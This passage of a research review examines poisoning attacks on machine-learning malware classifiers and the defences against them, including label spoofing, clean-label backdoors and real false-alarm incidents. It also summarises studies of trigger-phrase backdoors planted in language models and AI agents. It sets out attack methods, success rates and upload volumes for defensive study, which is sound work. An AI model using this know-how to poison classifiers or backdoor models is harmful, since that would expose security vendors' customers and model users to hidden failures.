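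| Trigger values | Harmless files used | Success, 2018 data | Success, 2024 data | Planted files found by an anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Random | 78% | 16% | 100% |
| Rare | Similar to malware | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Common in harmless files | Random | 47% | 7% | About 1% or less |
| Common in harmless files | Similar to malware | 87% | 72% | 3% or less |

The attack that looked strong on older data mostly failed on newer data when the attacker used random files, but it worked again when the attacker chose files that looked like malware. The results are averages of three runs, and some varied a lot between runs. Utomo and colleagues also found that a trigger can be both strong and hard to detect. On the 2024 data, one of their new ways of choosing values hid 99% of the malware, while the filter found only 10% of the planted files.

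But the researchers changed numbers in a table and didn't build working programs. A real attacker might not find enough harmless programs that look malicious, and would need to know the classifier's features to recognise such programs.

Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, solved part of this problem by altering harmless programs to make them look malicious. They attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and a newer variant. In their experiment, the vendor updated a trained model on 32,000 files.

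A plain trigger worked about as poorly as Burke's results would suggest. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 320 files, it succeeded 5% of the time against MalConv and 10% against the variant. Even at a poisoning rate of 10%, it succeeded only 31% and 27% of the time, respectively. When Xin and colleagues first altered the harmless files to look suspicious, the success rate at 1% poisoning rose to 65–73% against MalConv, but only to about 14% against the variant.

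However, a more carefully designed trigger from earlier research worked better against the variant than against MalConv. Without special preparation of the harmless files, its success rate at 1% was 65% against the variant and 10% against MalConv. With that preparation, it was at least 89% against either model. So a classifier that looks robust in one experiment may be robust only to the trigger used in that experiment.

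Making a harmless file look like malware could easily make it lose its benign label, so Xin and colleagues scanned 200 of their altered programs on VirusTotal. The files averaged about 0.5 detections each, and only 1% had five or more. When they used content from real malware instead, 97% of the files had five or more detections and the attack stopped working. Some files from the first version would still fail Joyce and colleagues' stricter rule, which allows a benign file no detections.

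Xin and colleagues' attacker also needs to get the old model's score for many versions of each file. Someone able to extract the score can do this with a model on customers' machines, but it is much harder with a cloud model that returns only a verdict.

These results suggest that the choice of trigger explains the disagreement better than the poisoning rate does, since Xin and colleagues' plain trigger still did poorly at ten times the usual rate. A decision tree can learn a false rule only from features that the trigger changes, so a trigger that leaves the influential ones unchanged will do very little. This might also explain why Burke found trees more resistant than neural networks, while Severi and colleagues found the opposite after choosing their features with SHAP. Shapira and colleagues, who didn't choose their trigger that way, also found the tree-based classifier slightly harder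 to fool, and they needed a very high poisoning rate.

Burke's report is good evidence that a careless backdoor will probably fail, but weak evidence that a careful one will. It covers many conditions, the code is public, and the experiments start by altering actual programs instead of tables of features. But it is a single-author university report, and the repository's summary doesn't break down the results by trigger or poisoning rate. "Generally below 4%" also leaves room for exceptions, which a determined attacker would look for.

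The opposing results also have limitations. The 99% success rates against tree-based classifiers came from altering tables of features. Xin and colleagues used working files, but against neural networks with a small training set. They checked that 2,000 of the altered programs still had a valid structure but didn't run them. The largest training set in any of these experiments had 600,000 files, 3% of the example vendor's.

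## Can an outsider make the labels wrong?

A backdoor planted with correctly labelled samples needs a trigger, which the attacker has to build into every piece of malware they want to hide. An attacker who can get samples mislabelled can work without a trigger. If enough near-copies of a program enter the training set with the wrong label, the classifier learns to misclassify the original program, even though the attacker hasn't changed it. In laboratory tests, as few as five planted copies were enough. Getting harmless software labelled malicious is much easier than getting malware labelled harmless. Real attackers have tricked antivirus products into flagging harmless software, although no public account shows that they damaged a trained model.

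### Small changes, opposite labels

Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malware. An engine that recognises a program by one short pattern can miss it if a few bytes change, and can also flag a harmless file that happens to contain the same pattern. A trained classifier combines evidence from the whole file, so the same few bytes hardly affect it.

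Suppose an engine recognises a malicious program of a million bytes by a sequence of ten. An attacker who overwrites those ten bytes may turn the verdict from malicious to benign. In the example vendor's list of 2,568 features, a few byte frequencies shift by about a thousandth of a percentage point and most of the other numbers stay the same. If A(x) is the label that the engines give to file x, and φ(x) is its list of features, the attacker wants an altered file x′ for which

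A(x′) ≠ A(x), but φ(x′) ≈ φ(x)

The vendor then trains on the features of x′ with the wrong label. Since the original file has almost the same features, the classifier tends to misclassify it too.

An attacker can alter a sample so that the automatic labeller gives it the wrong label. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) calls this *label spoofing*. The paper uses the term for harmless software that engines flag as malicious, but the term fits malicious software that engines label harmless just as well.

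A label-spoofing attacker can succeed with much less knowledge than one who plants a backdoor. Hiding most of the features from the attacker nearly stopped the attack that Suciu and colleagues tested. But a label spoofer mainly studies the antivirus engines, whose verdicts anyone can see by uploading a file.

It is easier for an attacker to get a harmless program labeled malicious than to get malware labeled benign. Under Joyce and colleagues' rule, a program counts as malicious once five unrelated products flag it, and as benign only if none do. With about 70 products in use, the attacker has to fool only five unrelated ones to get a harmless program flagged, but all of them to get malware cleared.

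Most criminals would want malware to be labeled safe. A competitor or an extortionist might instead want a false alarm on a popular program, which can hurt its maker and its users. But customers soon complain about false alarms, and the security vendor can put the program on an allow-list. When a classifier misses malware, the vendor may not receive any complaints.

### Harmless apps with a known malicious file inside

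Lan and colleagues' method, AndroVenom, takes a small file that many antivirus engines recognise as malware and hides it in a harmless Android app. The app never uses the file, so it should behave as before, but the engines flag the app because it contains the file.

Where the file is hidden matters as much as the file itself. Lan and colleagues put it in a resource folder that three well-known Android feature sets (Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan) all ignore. A classifier built on those features can only associate the malicious label with the app's ordinary properties. If it had a feature for the hidden file, it could learn to associate the label with the file instead, and the attack would probably do much less harm. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* makes this criticism too. None of the leading research detectors that Lan and colleagues reviewed examined the folder, but a vendor could start doing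 so, and its competitors couldn't tell from outside.

The labelling half of the attack worked on VirusTotal itself. Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps, and engines flagged all of them. On average, 13 of the 62 available engines flagged each app, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 20. As a control, the researchers unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything, and no engine flagged them. So the hidden file caused the detections, and 13 is well above the cut-offs of four or five that dataset builders use.

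A second test ran 14 antivirus products on simulated phones with no internet connection, and nine still worked. Each of the 19,067 apps that the researchers managed to install triggered a detection from at least one of the nine, but far fewer products flagged the apps than on VirusTotal. A vendor that labels files with a few offline engines might therefore get different labels from one that uses VirusTotal's counts.

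Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning to avoid contaminating public data. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained the classifier on 80% of them. In one experiment, they marked randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious to make the classifier worse in general. The table shows the classifier's recall with Drebin's features at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Poisoning rate | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
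|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 1% | 57% | 84% | 43% |
| 10% | 40% | 77% | 6% |
| 20% | 23% | 72% | 8% |

The boosted trees, the kind of model the example vendor uses, lost about one point at a poisoning rate of 1%, which is less than the variation between runs. An attacker would need millions of files to do serious general damage to a training set of 20 million, so this attack shouldn't worry the vendor much.

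Damaging one app's reputation took far less poisoning. The researchers added slightly different copies of TikTok's features to the training data, all labeled malicious, and repeated this over ten random splits of the data. The table gives the share of runs in which the classifier then flagged the real TikTok app.

| Planted copies | Poisoning rate | Boosted trees, 1% false positives | Boosted trees, 0.1% false positives | Linear model, 0.1% false positives |
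|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 500 | 1.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Five copies were enough only at the looser threshold. At the stricter one, the attack took 500 copies to work every time against the trees, and the linear model never flagged the app, even with 1,000. A strict threshold lets more malware through, but it also protects harmless software from this attack. Vendors who allow only one false alarm in 100,000 would probably be even harder to fool this way, though Lan and colleagues didn't test that.

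The result depends on the model. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on MaMaDroid's or MalScan's features, five copies succeeded in 80–90% of runs even at the stricter threshold.

A filter that compared each training example's label with those of its nearest neighbours didn't solve the problem, because the planted copies were one another's neighbours and shared the same wrong label. With 100 copies and the stricter threshold, one setting of the filter cut the attack's success against boosted trees from 80% to 30%, but the classifier's recall fell from 87% to 78%. Another setting cut the attack's success to zero, but recall fell to 69%. At the looser threshold, the filter made no difference.

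These copies were rows of numbers, and the researchers labelled them malicious themselves. Each half of AndroVenom therefore works on its own, but nobody has shown the whole attack working, from uploading a doctored TikTok to misleading a classifier. Altering an app also breaks its digital signature, so a vendor could use the genuine signature to recognise the real TikTok and exempt it from detection.

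### Changing labels in both directions

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* describes an attack called Bi-Iocane, which uses an engine's changing verdicts on altered copies of a file to find the few bytes that the engine reacts to. It overwrites those bytes to get malware cleared, or inserts fragments that the engine associates with malware into a harmless program to get it flagged. The attack doesn't need a part of the file that the model ignores. It then makes many slightly different versions of each altered file for the victim to collect. The altered malware doesn't have to run, since it only needs to enter the training set.

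The researchers tried this on 13 commercial and free antivirus engines. Targeting one engine at a time, they got 91% of malicious files labeled harmless on average, ranging from 83% for Microsoft Defender to 99% for three other engines. Getting harmless files labeled malicious was a little harder. The researchers found no effective fragment for three engines, and succeeded 86% of the time on average against the other ten.

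They then chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless Windows programs as targets, and combined the changes for different engines in the same files. They labelled a file benign only if all 13 engines did. An attacker who wants malware cleared therefore needs all 13 engines to miss it, while one who wants a program flagged needs only one detection.

Next, they added 5 to 100 altered versions of each target to a training set drawn from 241,070 programs, and retrained eight detectors. Some detectors used lists of features, while others read raw bytes, program instructions or an image made from the file. An attack succeeded if the detector misjudged the unaltered target.

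| Planted files per target | Poisoning rate per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 65% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 1.0% | 91% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 3.7% | 98% | 92% |

The main result is the 92.08% average success rate in the last row. The 0.06% listed with it is the share of the training data poisoned for one target, while the whole experiment poisoned 3.7%. Attacks on one malicious and one harmless program, each targeted alone, also succeeded against all eight detectors with 100 planted files. This suggests that 0.06% is a fair figure for a single target, although two programs are a small test.

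The detector most like the example vendor's used the same general kind of features and was among the easier ones to mislead. With 13-engine labels, the attack succeeded 77% of the time with five files per target and 93% with 100. It barely changed the ordinary performance of any of the detectors. The researchers also tried six published defences against poisoning, but with 13-engine labels the attack still succeeded 82–87% of the time on average.

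At 100 files per target, the attack on malware succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 88% for the attack on harmless programs. The researchers think the rate for harmless programs was lower because the fragments they inserted for several engines made those files less like the originals. So the classifier readily learns the error once malware has the wrong label, and the hard part for an attacker is getting that label assigned.

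The test on VirusTotal showed how hard that still is. The researchers uploaded 30 programs of each kind before and after alteration.

| Files | Average detections before | Average detections after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless programs | 0 | 25.9 |
| Malware | 52.4 | 29.4 |

On average, the altered harmless programs would count as malicious under any of the usual rules. So would the altered malware, since 29 detections is far above every cut-off. The researchers suggest that they could evade more engines with further small changes, but this is an extrapolation, and they haven't shown that an outsider can get recognised malware labelled harmless on VirusTotal.

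The drop of 23 detections is still striking because the researchers had studied only 13 engines. Some vendors license each other's engines, so one change may remove detections from several products. If so, 70 engines would be a weaker safeguard than 70 independent ones.

Both directions also depend on the large assumption that the victim collects the planted files. The researchers put the files straight into the training set. They acknowledge that a real vendor might check where files came from, remove near-duplicates, scan files again later or ask a person to review them. A hundred variants of one program would be an obvious target for a duplicate filter.

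The attack would probably also be less effective in practice because the 60 targets came from the test set, so the detectors hadn't trained on the originals with their correct labels. A real vendor's archive would probably hold many correctly labelled copies of a well-known program, which should help the classifier label it correctly. The antivirus engines recognised the malicious targets before the attack, so a product that also uses signatures could still catch one that the vendor's classifier started to miss.

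For the example vendor, 0.06% of the training set is 12,000 files. If the vendor picks its feed files at random, an attacker would have to upload about 60,000 files in a month, or 2,000 a day. A backdoor at a poisoning rate of 1% would take far more, about a million uploads. The attack might need even fewer than 60,000 if its success depends on the number of planted files close to the target rather than their share of the whole set. But it causes only one program to be misjudged, whereas a backdoor could hide any malware that carries the trigger.

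### How far can one engine's mistake spread?

Label spoofing gets easier if antivirus companies copy each other. Kaspersky tested this publicly around 2010 by creating ten harmless files and telling VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the files, according to an August 2015 Reuters report carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*.

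Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had done something similar. It had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and described them as harmless. Seven products flagged the files anyway, and a week later about half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. This is one executive's recollection of a test involving two files, but it fits Kaspersky's result.

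A cut-off of five detections may sometimes be met by one company's mistake and four copies of it. Joyce and colleagues require that the products have no known business ties, which removes some of this dependence but can't remove informal copying. Copying may since have become rarer, because by 2015, according to iTnews, security companies had grown less willing to trust a competitor's verdict.

### Doctored files, 2012–2013

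The best-documented real attacks used harmless programs that someone had altered to look malicious. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility program. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, but they had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Hong Jia and Dennis Batchelder of Microsoft described the incident later that year in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. They traced the errors to hundreds of crafted files that had reached the company's automated systems on 6 March.

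Batchelder told Reuters that someone had inserted bad code into a legitimate printer file. Microsoft's systems had classified the altered file as malicious, then quarantined the real one because it looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found thousands of other good files altered in the same way. In October 2013, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) described thousands of crafted files and suspect telemetry reports every month, so attackers were apparently using the customer channel as well as public uploads.

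Kaspersky described a similar attack on its own products. In November 2012, the products began flagging the Steam game client, a Mail.ru game program and the Chinese messaging program QQ as malicious. According to Eugene Kaspersky's *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), the company had been receiving slightly modified copies of these programs for months through VirusTotal and other exchanges. Its systems classified several dozen of these copies as malicious and stored them in a database. When the real developers released updates, the systems flagged the new files because they closely matched copies in the database.

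Outsiders uploaded altered copies of programs, and automated systems gave the copies the wrong label, which harmed the original programs. AndroVenom and Bi-Iocane try to do something very similar. The harm to customers is well established. But Kaspersky describes a comparison with stored files, and Microsoft describes an automated system that issued wrong detections. Neither company showed that a trained classifier had learned something false. A similarity search can fail after a single bad entry, while a classifier may need many, so the incidents don't show how many altered files it would take to mislead a model.

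It is also unknown who did it. In the 2015 Reuters report, two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of secretly campaigning to make rivals' products flag good files. They said the campaign had lasted more than ten years, peaked between 2009 and 2013, and targeted Microsoft, AVG and Avast, among others. Executives at all three companies had earlier said that unknown parties had tried to cause false alarms. AVG's former technology chief recalled that waves of bad samples came about four times a year for about four years, and stopped after the company added filters and improved its engine.

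Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations "complete nonsense" and pointed out that his company had been a victim too. Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Later that month, Reuters' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015) described emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky allegedly urged an attack on AVG. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be legitimate. The allegation against the company remains unproven, but the vendors' evidence that someone was doctoring files doesn't depend on it.

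### The VirusTotal case in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry, "VirusTotal Poisoning", looks like an example of this threat. According to MITRE, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had uploaded many variants of a single sample to VirusTotal within a short time. The variants shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same build time. Many wouldn't run, but several vendors still classified them as part of that family.

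MITRE states that these files poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the family. Its entry dates the incident to 2020 but doesn't name an affected model, report an increase in errors or cite any references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database of AI failures, repeats the account and credits McAfee but adds no evidence.

The labels may have been correct. The files came from real ransomware, and an analyst might reasonably give a broken copy the same name. The uploader could have been trying to poison a model, testing which changes the engines would detect, or just playing with a tool. The case is good evidence that one person can get many near-identical files into a shared feed and have vendors label them, but it doesn't show that this harmed a trained model.

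### False reports to Gmail

Spammers can supply false labels themselves, without having to fool a labeller. The false "not spam" reports to Gmail that Bursztein described are the clearest evidence of attackers deliberately targeting a trained security classifier. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that the company regularly saw advanced spam groups try this. Unlike the doctored files, the false reports were meant to get bad content through, which researchers haven't achieved on VirusTotal.

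He reports attempts but doesn't show that they did any damage. He recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and testing each new classifier on a fixed set of examples before release. If Google was already doing this in 2017, the attempts may have failed without any user noticing.

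## How many poisoned files does it take, and what filters them out?

Malware researchers usually report poisoning as a share of the training set, which makes attacks on large vendors seem to require many planted files. Recent work on language models suggests that a roughly fixed number of planted examples can be enough, regardless of how much clean data is in the training set. For the example vendor, that could reduce the number of files needed to attack one program from 12,000 to 100. Filters increase the number an attacker needs, but every filter that researchers have tested either discards good data or misses some kind of attack.

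### Share or number?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

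The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but never with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than twentyfold with little effect on the attack. The result comes from 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

The same was true of fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

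*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern for backdoors in AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Backdoors commonly took hold at about 1,000. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison.

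There are several reasons to doubt that malware classifiers behave the same way. The first is that a malware trigger made of common feature values also occurs in files that nobody planted, including malicious ones, and a larger training set has more of those files. If the planted files have to outweigh them, the planted share of the training set matters. Ordinary text rarely if ever contains a language model's trigger phrase, so adding clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor. A malware trigger made of rare values is closer to that case.

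The learning methods also differ. A language model learns through many small adjustments, each based on a batch of text, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of adjustments from batches that contain poison. The algorithm that builds the example vendor's decision trees usually uses all the training files at once and picks the test that removes the most error. The model has room for a limited number of tests, so a test that corrects errors on 100 planted files must compete with tests that correct errors on thousands of ordinary ones, and this competition increases with more training data.

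Finally, Souly and colleagues' attacker could write anything in the poisoned documents. An outsider who uploads programs has to get past a labeller.

Theory doesn't settle how many poisoned files an attack needs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives proofs that one poisoned example can be enough for some simple models. Earlier proofs either gave their best results when a large share of the data was poisoned or assumed a large fixed number of poisoned examples. A proof that an attack exists doesn't mean that an outsider could build a working program to carry it out.

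Experiments on malware also can't settle whether the number of planted files or their share of the training data matters, because most of them add more planted files to a training set of fixed size, so both rise together. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, 100 mislabelled files per target were 0.06% of the training data. The same attack on the example vendor might still need only 100 files, or it might need 12,000 to match that share, or any number in between.

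If the vendor picks feed files at random, getting 100 planted files picked takes only about 500 uploads in a month, or 17 a day, instead of 60,000. One person could upload that many by hand. Until someone runs the experiment on a large malware dataset, the vendor would be wise to plan for the smaller number.

### When a few requests are enough

In one kind of firewall, the learning rule determines whether the number of poisoned requests or their share of the traffic matters. *WAPP* (2026) describes a web application firewall, which screens requests to a website. The firewall learns from live traffic what people normally type into each field of a form, then blocks everything else. An attacker can poison it by sending malicious requests that the site's existing filters miss.

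The researchers first let the firewall learn without protection. They used the username field of a practice website and about 990 clean requests, then tested ten attacks.

| Poisoned share of training requests | Approximate number | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

*WAPP* classes the firewall as "Degraded" at 0.2% and "Broken" at 0.5%. It probably fails at such low levels because it had no minimum frequency for special characters. A rule that permits any character that has appeared once will still permit it no matter how many clean requests are added.

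The most useful protection was to have the firewall permit a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values for that field, which means an attacker needs a large share of the traffic. A simulated attacker who used 60 internet addresses for more than 12 hours got the chosen character into at most half of the values, and no attacks got through.

But the same rule blocked many legitimate users. With the default protections on, no attacks passed through the username field even at 10% poisoning, but the firewall rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. In a free-text comment field, it rejected every legitimate comment in the test. Lowering the minimum to 10% removed the false alarms on another set of 43 usernames and still stopped all 13 real attacks, but the patient attacker's 50% would presumably have exceeded that lower minimum.

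A broader test used 1,080 clean requests and 116 poisoned ones. Seven protections together reduced the share of attacks let through from 35% to 9%. *WAPP* also gives a combined score for resistance to poisoning, based on that share and on the share of learned rules that let through at least one attack. The score rose from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method of profiling web requests. The false-positive rate was 2.2%, but this test excluded free text with a lot of punctuation. All the traffic was simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real site would block its customers.

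### Mislabelled malware in a monthly feed

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the example vendor's situation. The defender trains boosted trees on private files, then adds new files from an outside feed and retrains. The attacker can't see the private files but knows roughly which features the defender uses.

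The attacker trains a stand-in model, a random forest, on public data. Its recall on the test files was only 76.8%, against 94.7% for the defender's classifier. The attacker then alters malware until the stand-in classifies it as harmless, adding either entries to the list of outside functions the malware uses or sections taken from harmless programs. These changes are meant to leave the malware working.

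The researchers assumed that the altered malware entered the training set with a benign label. They compared five mixtures of changes, of which these three show the range:

| Changes to each malicious file | Poisoning rate | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 |
| 2 added imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 |
| 2 added sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 |
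| 8 added imports and 8 added sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 |

The smallest batch did by far the most damage, raising the number of malicious files the classifier missed from 53 to 140 out of 1,000. Dolejš and colleagues saw no measurable harm when the same kinds of files had correct labels, so the false labels caused the damage. Adding two imports fooled the stand-in on only 2.9% of the malware, but the stand-in already missed many of the other files. The most harmful batch may therefore have been mostly ordinary, mislabeled malware that the attacker had hardly needed to disguise.

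The drop in recall is probably less serious than it looks. The classifier still ranked files about as well as before, since AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, hardly changed. But its threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, and its false-positive rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. A defender who lowered the threshold until the false-positive rate returned to 3.2% would probably recover much of the lost recall.

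The poison may well have moved the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.5% when they trained the classifier. If they chose the threshold using data from the poisoned training set, high-scoring malware with a benign label would have counted as a false alarm, and the threshold would have had to rise to meet that target. A vendor can avoid this by setting its threshold only on vetted files. Still, AUC averages over every threshold, so it can hide damage at the very low false-positive rates that vendors need.

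The defence was a filter made of three smaller classifiers. One examined how often each byte value occurs, another the text strings and libraries, and the third the file's structure. The researchers trained them on separate data, and a new file could enter the training set only if all three agreed. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. The structural classifier alone stopped 94.2%, so the other two added little.

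That 95.6% doesn't apply to the most damaging batch, whose files had only two added imports. Dolejš and colleagues say the filter is good at spotting added imports, but they give no rate for those files. The heavily altered files that it stopped had lowered recall by less than two points.

The filter also kept only 84.5% of the clean data. If the example vendor applied it to the public feed, it would reject about 1.24 million of the 8 million files each month. Many of these would presumably be unusual but harmless programs, which a classifier needs in its training data to avoid false alarms.

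Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many planted files an attack needs. If 4.4% of planted files get through, the attacker has to submit about 23 times as many as without the filter. An attack that needs 12,000 files in the training set would then take about 1.4 million uploads a month, or roughly 45,000 a day. One that needs 100 would take about 11,000 a month, which a simple script could manage.

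The experiment used only 12,500 files, a fifth of them for the final test, so a single false alarm changes the false-positive rate by nearly 0.1 percentage points. That is too coarse to measure performance at the false-positive rates of 0.1% or less that production systems require. The experiment also covered only one round of poisoning, whereas a real attacker could return every month.

### What routine controls catch

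Removing near-duplicates is an obvious defence against label spoofing. Dolejš and colleagues cleaned their own data this way, using fingerprints that are similar for similar files. If the vendor keeps one file from each group, 100 planted variants might shrink to one. But the vendor also loses some real variety, because malware authors release many near-copies and legitimate programs have many versions. An attacker can make the variants less alike, but this makes them less like the target too. Duplicate removal does little against a backdoor whose trigger sits in thousands of unrelated programs.

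Clustering works better against such backdoors. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, built a filter around the fact that a strong trigger has to use influential features. It works in four steps:

1. Find the most influential features, 16 of them for Windows programs.
2. Group the files with benign labels by those features alone, and assume that the largest group is clean.
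3. Train a model on that group and all the malware, then add the groups that the model handles best, a few at a time, retraining after each addition.
4. Stop after adding 80% of the groups and discard the rest.

The basic filter was tested on 60,000 Windows programs with boosted trees. At a poisoning rate of 4%, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 6%, but at 2% it cut it only from 59% to 21%. A refined version also used the change in the model's error on each group of programs when that group was added to the training data. This version reduced success to about 6–7% at every poisoning rate tested. On network traffic, the basic filter reduced success from 88% to almost zero at 1% poisoning.

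For Windows programs, discarding suspicious files gave a false-positive rate of about 2%, compared with about 1.65% when the researchers kept the files and overwrote only their influential features. But overwriting didn't stop the attack, which succeeded 68% of the time at 2% poisoning, more often than with no defence. The researchers also point out that an attacker who knows about the filter could mix unimportant features into the trigger, which would weaken the backdoor but make the planted files harder to group. Label spoofing that gets malware marked harmless has no trigger to find, and the defences tested in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* did little against it.

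Delayed labelling gives antivirus companies time to correct their mistakes. It can stop label spoofing if the engines change their verdicts during the wait, but it doesn't stop clean-label poisoning. It also delays training on the newest malware. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) cites a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day, so a 30-day wait would hold back about 13.5 million.

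The alternatives to waiting aren't much better. Expert labelling is too slow for this volume. *ADAPT* (2025) has the classifier label new files itself, which saves that labour. *ADAPT* says the method should offer some resistance to random mistakes, but it describes targeted poisoning as an open problem. An attacker would only have to fool the current model, because the next one would train on the wrong label.

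A trusted holdout set is a collection of vetted files that never enters training. The vendor can use it to set the threshold and to test every new model before release. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a set with 20 files from each malware family caught 99% of the attacks aimed at whole families, but almost none of those aimed at a single file. A holdout set also can't reveal a backdoor unless some of its files contain the trigger. Keeping the set current takes analysts' time, and a model that passes a test on outdated files may still fail on new malware.

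Vetted files can also help repair a poisoned model, but the vendor would need a lot of them. Severi and colleagues tried a method that trains a neural network on random labels to erase what it has learned, then restores its ability with clean data. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set didn't stop a backdoor in a network-traffic classifier. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't remove the backdoor completely. The example vendor's 1 million vetted files are 5% of its training set. The method was designed for neural networks, so the vendor's decision trees would need a different one.

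A source cap limits how many files the vendor takes from any one contributor. Bursztein recommended a similar measure for spam filters. A cap stops a careless attacker who uses one account, but it also excludes honest contributors who submit files in bulk. If the vendor could identify uploaders and helped set a limit of 100 files per account each month, an attacker who needs 60,000 uploads in a month would need 600 accounts, while one who needs 500 would need five. In *WAPP*, a cap on each internet address made no difference in any test and was off by default.

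Retraining helps only if the poison is gone from the data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoors, although some lasted longer than others for reasons they couldn't explain. A vendor that retrains on its whole archive every month doesn't get this benefit. If it trains only on new files, the effect of old poison may fade, but the model also tends to get worse at detecting old malware. A vendor therefore needs to record where each file came from so that it can delete a suspect batch and retrain.

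Some vendors might retrain only when a separate model, called a drift detector, flags a change in incoming files. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that poisoning affects these detectors differently from malware classifiers, so testing the classifier alone doesn't establish that the combination is safe.

### Can a defence come with a guarantee?

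A filter that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. With certified defences, researchers instead try to prove a limit on the damage any attack of a given size can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) did this in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* for a defender who removes outliers and then trains a simple linear classifier.

Their method uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. Suppose the attacker adds ε planted examples for every clean one. For any candidate model, they calculate

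bound = average loss on the clean data + ε × the largest loss that any permitted example can cause

and then search for the model that makes this sum smallest. Removing outliers helps because it limits how extreme a permitted example can be. For instance, if the average clean loss is 0.05, the largest permitted loss is 4 and ε is 3%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. With the type of loss they use, the error rate can't exceed the average loss, so the trained classifier should get at most about 17% of cases wrong.

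The bound is approximate. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for errors on training data to predict errors on new data, and that removing outliers does not change the clean data much. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for malware, because new files differ from old ones and many harmless programs are unusual.

Results already varied greatly by dataset in 2017. For the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that 30% poisoning could raise the error to at most about 7%. On film reviews, an attack with only 3% poisoning raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had many irrelevant features, which made poisoned reviews easier to hide. A malware classifier with thousands of features is probably closer to the film reviews.

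The 7% limit was also calculated for a filter based on clean data. When the filter was based on the poisoned data instead, an attack with 30% poisoning raised the error on the digits to 40%. That is a good reason to build filters from vetted files where possible. A limit on average error offers little protection against someone who wants to hide one malicious file.

Later methods guarantee a minimum number of planted files that an attacker would need to change each prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A planted file lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 200 of 250 models call a file malicious and 50 call it harmless, the attacker needs at least 75 planted files to erase the majority.

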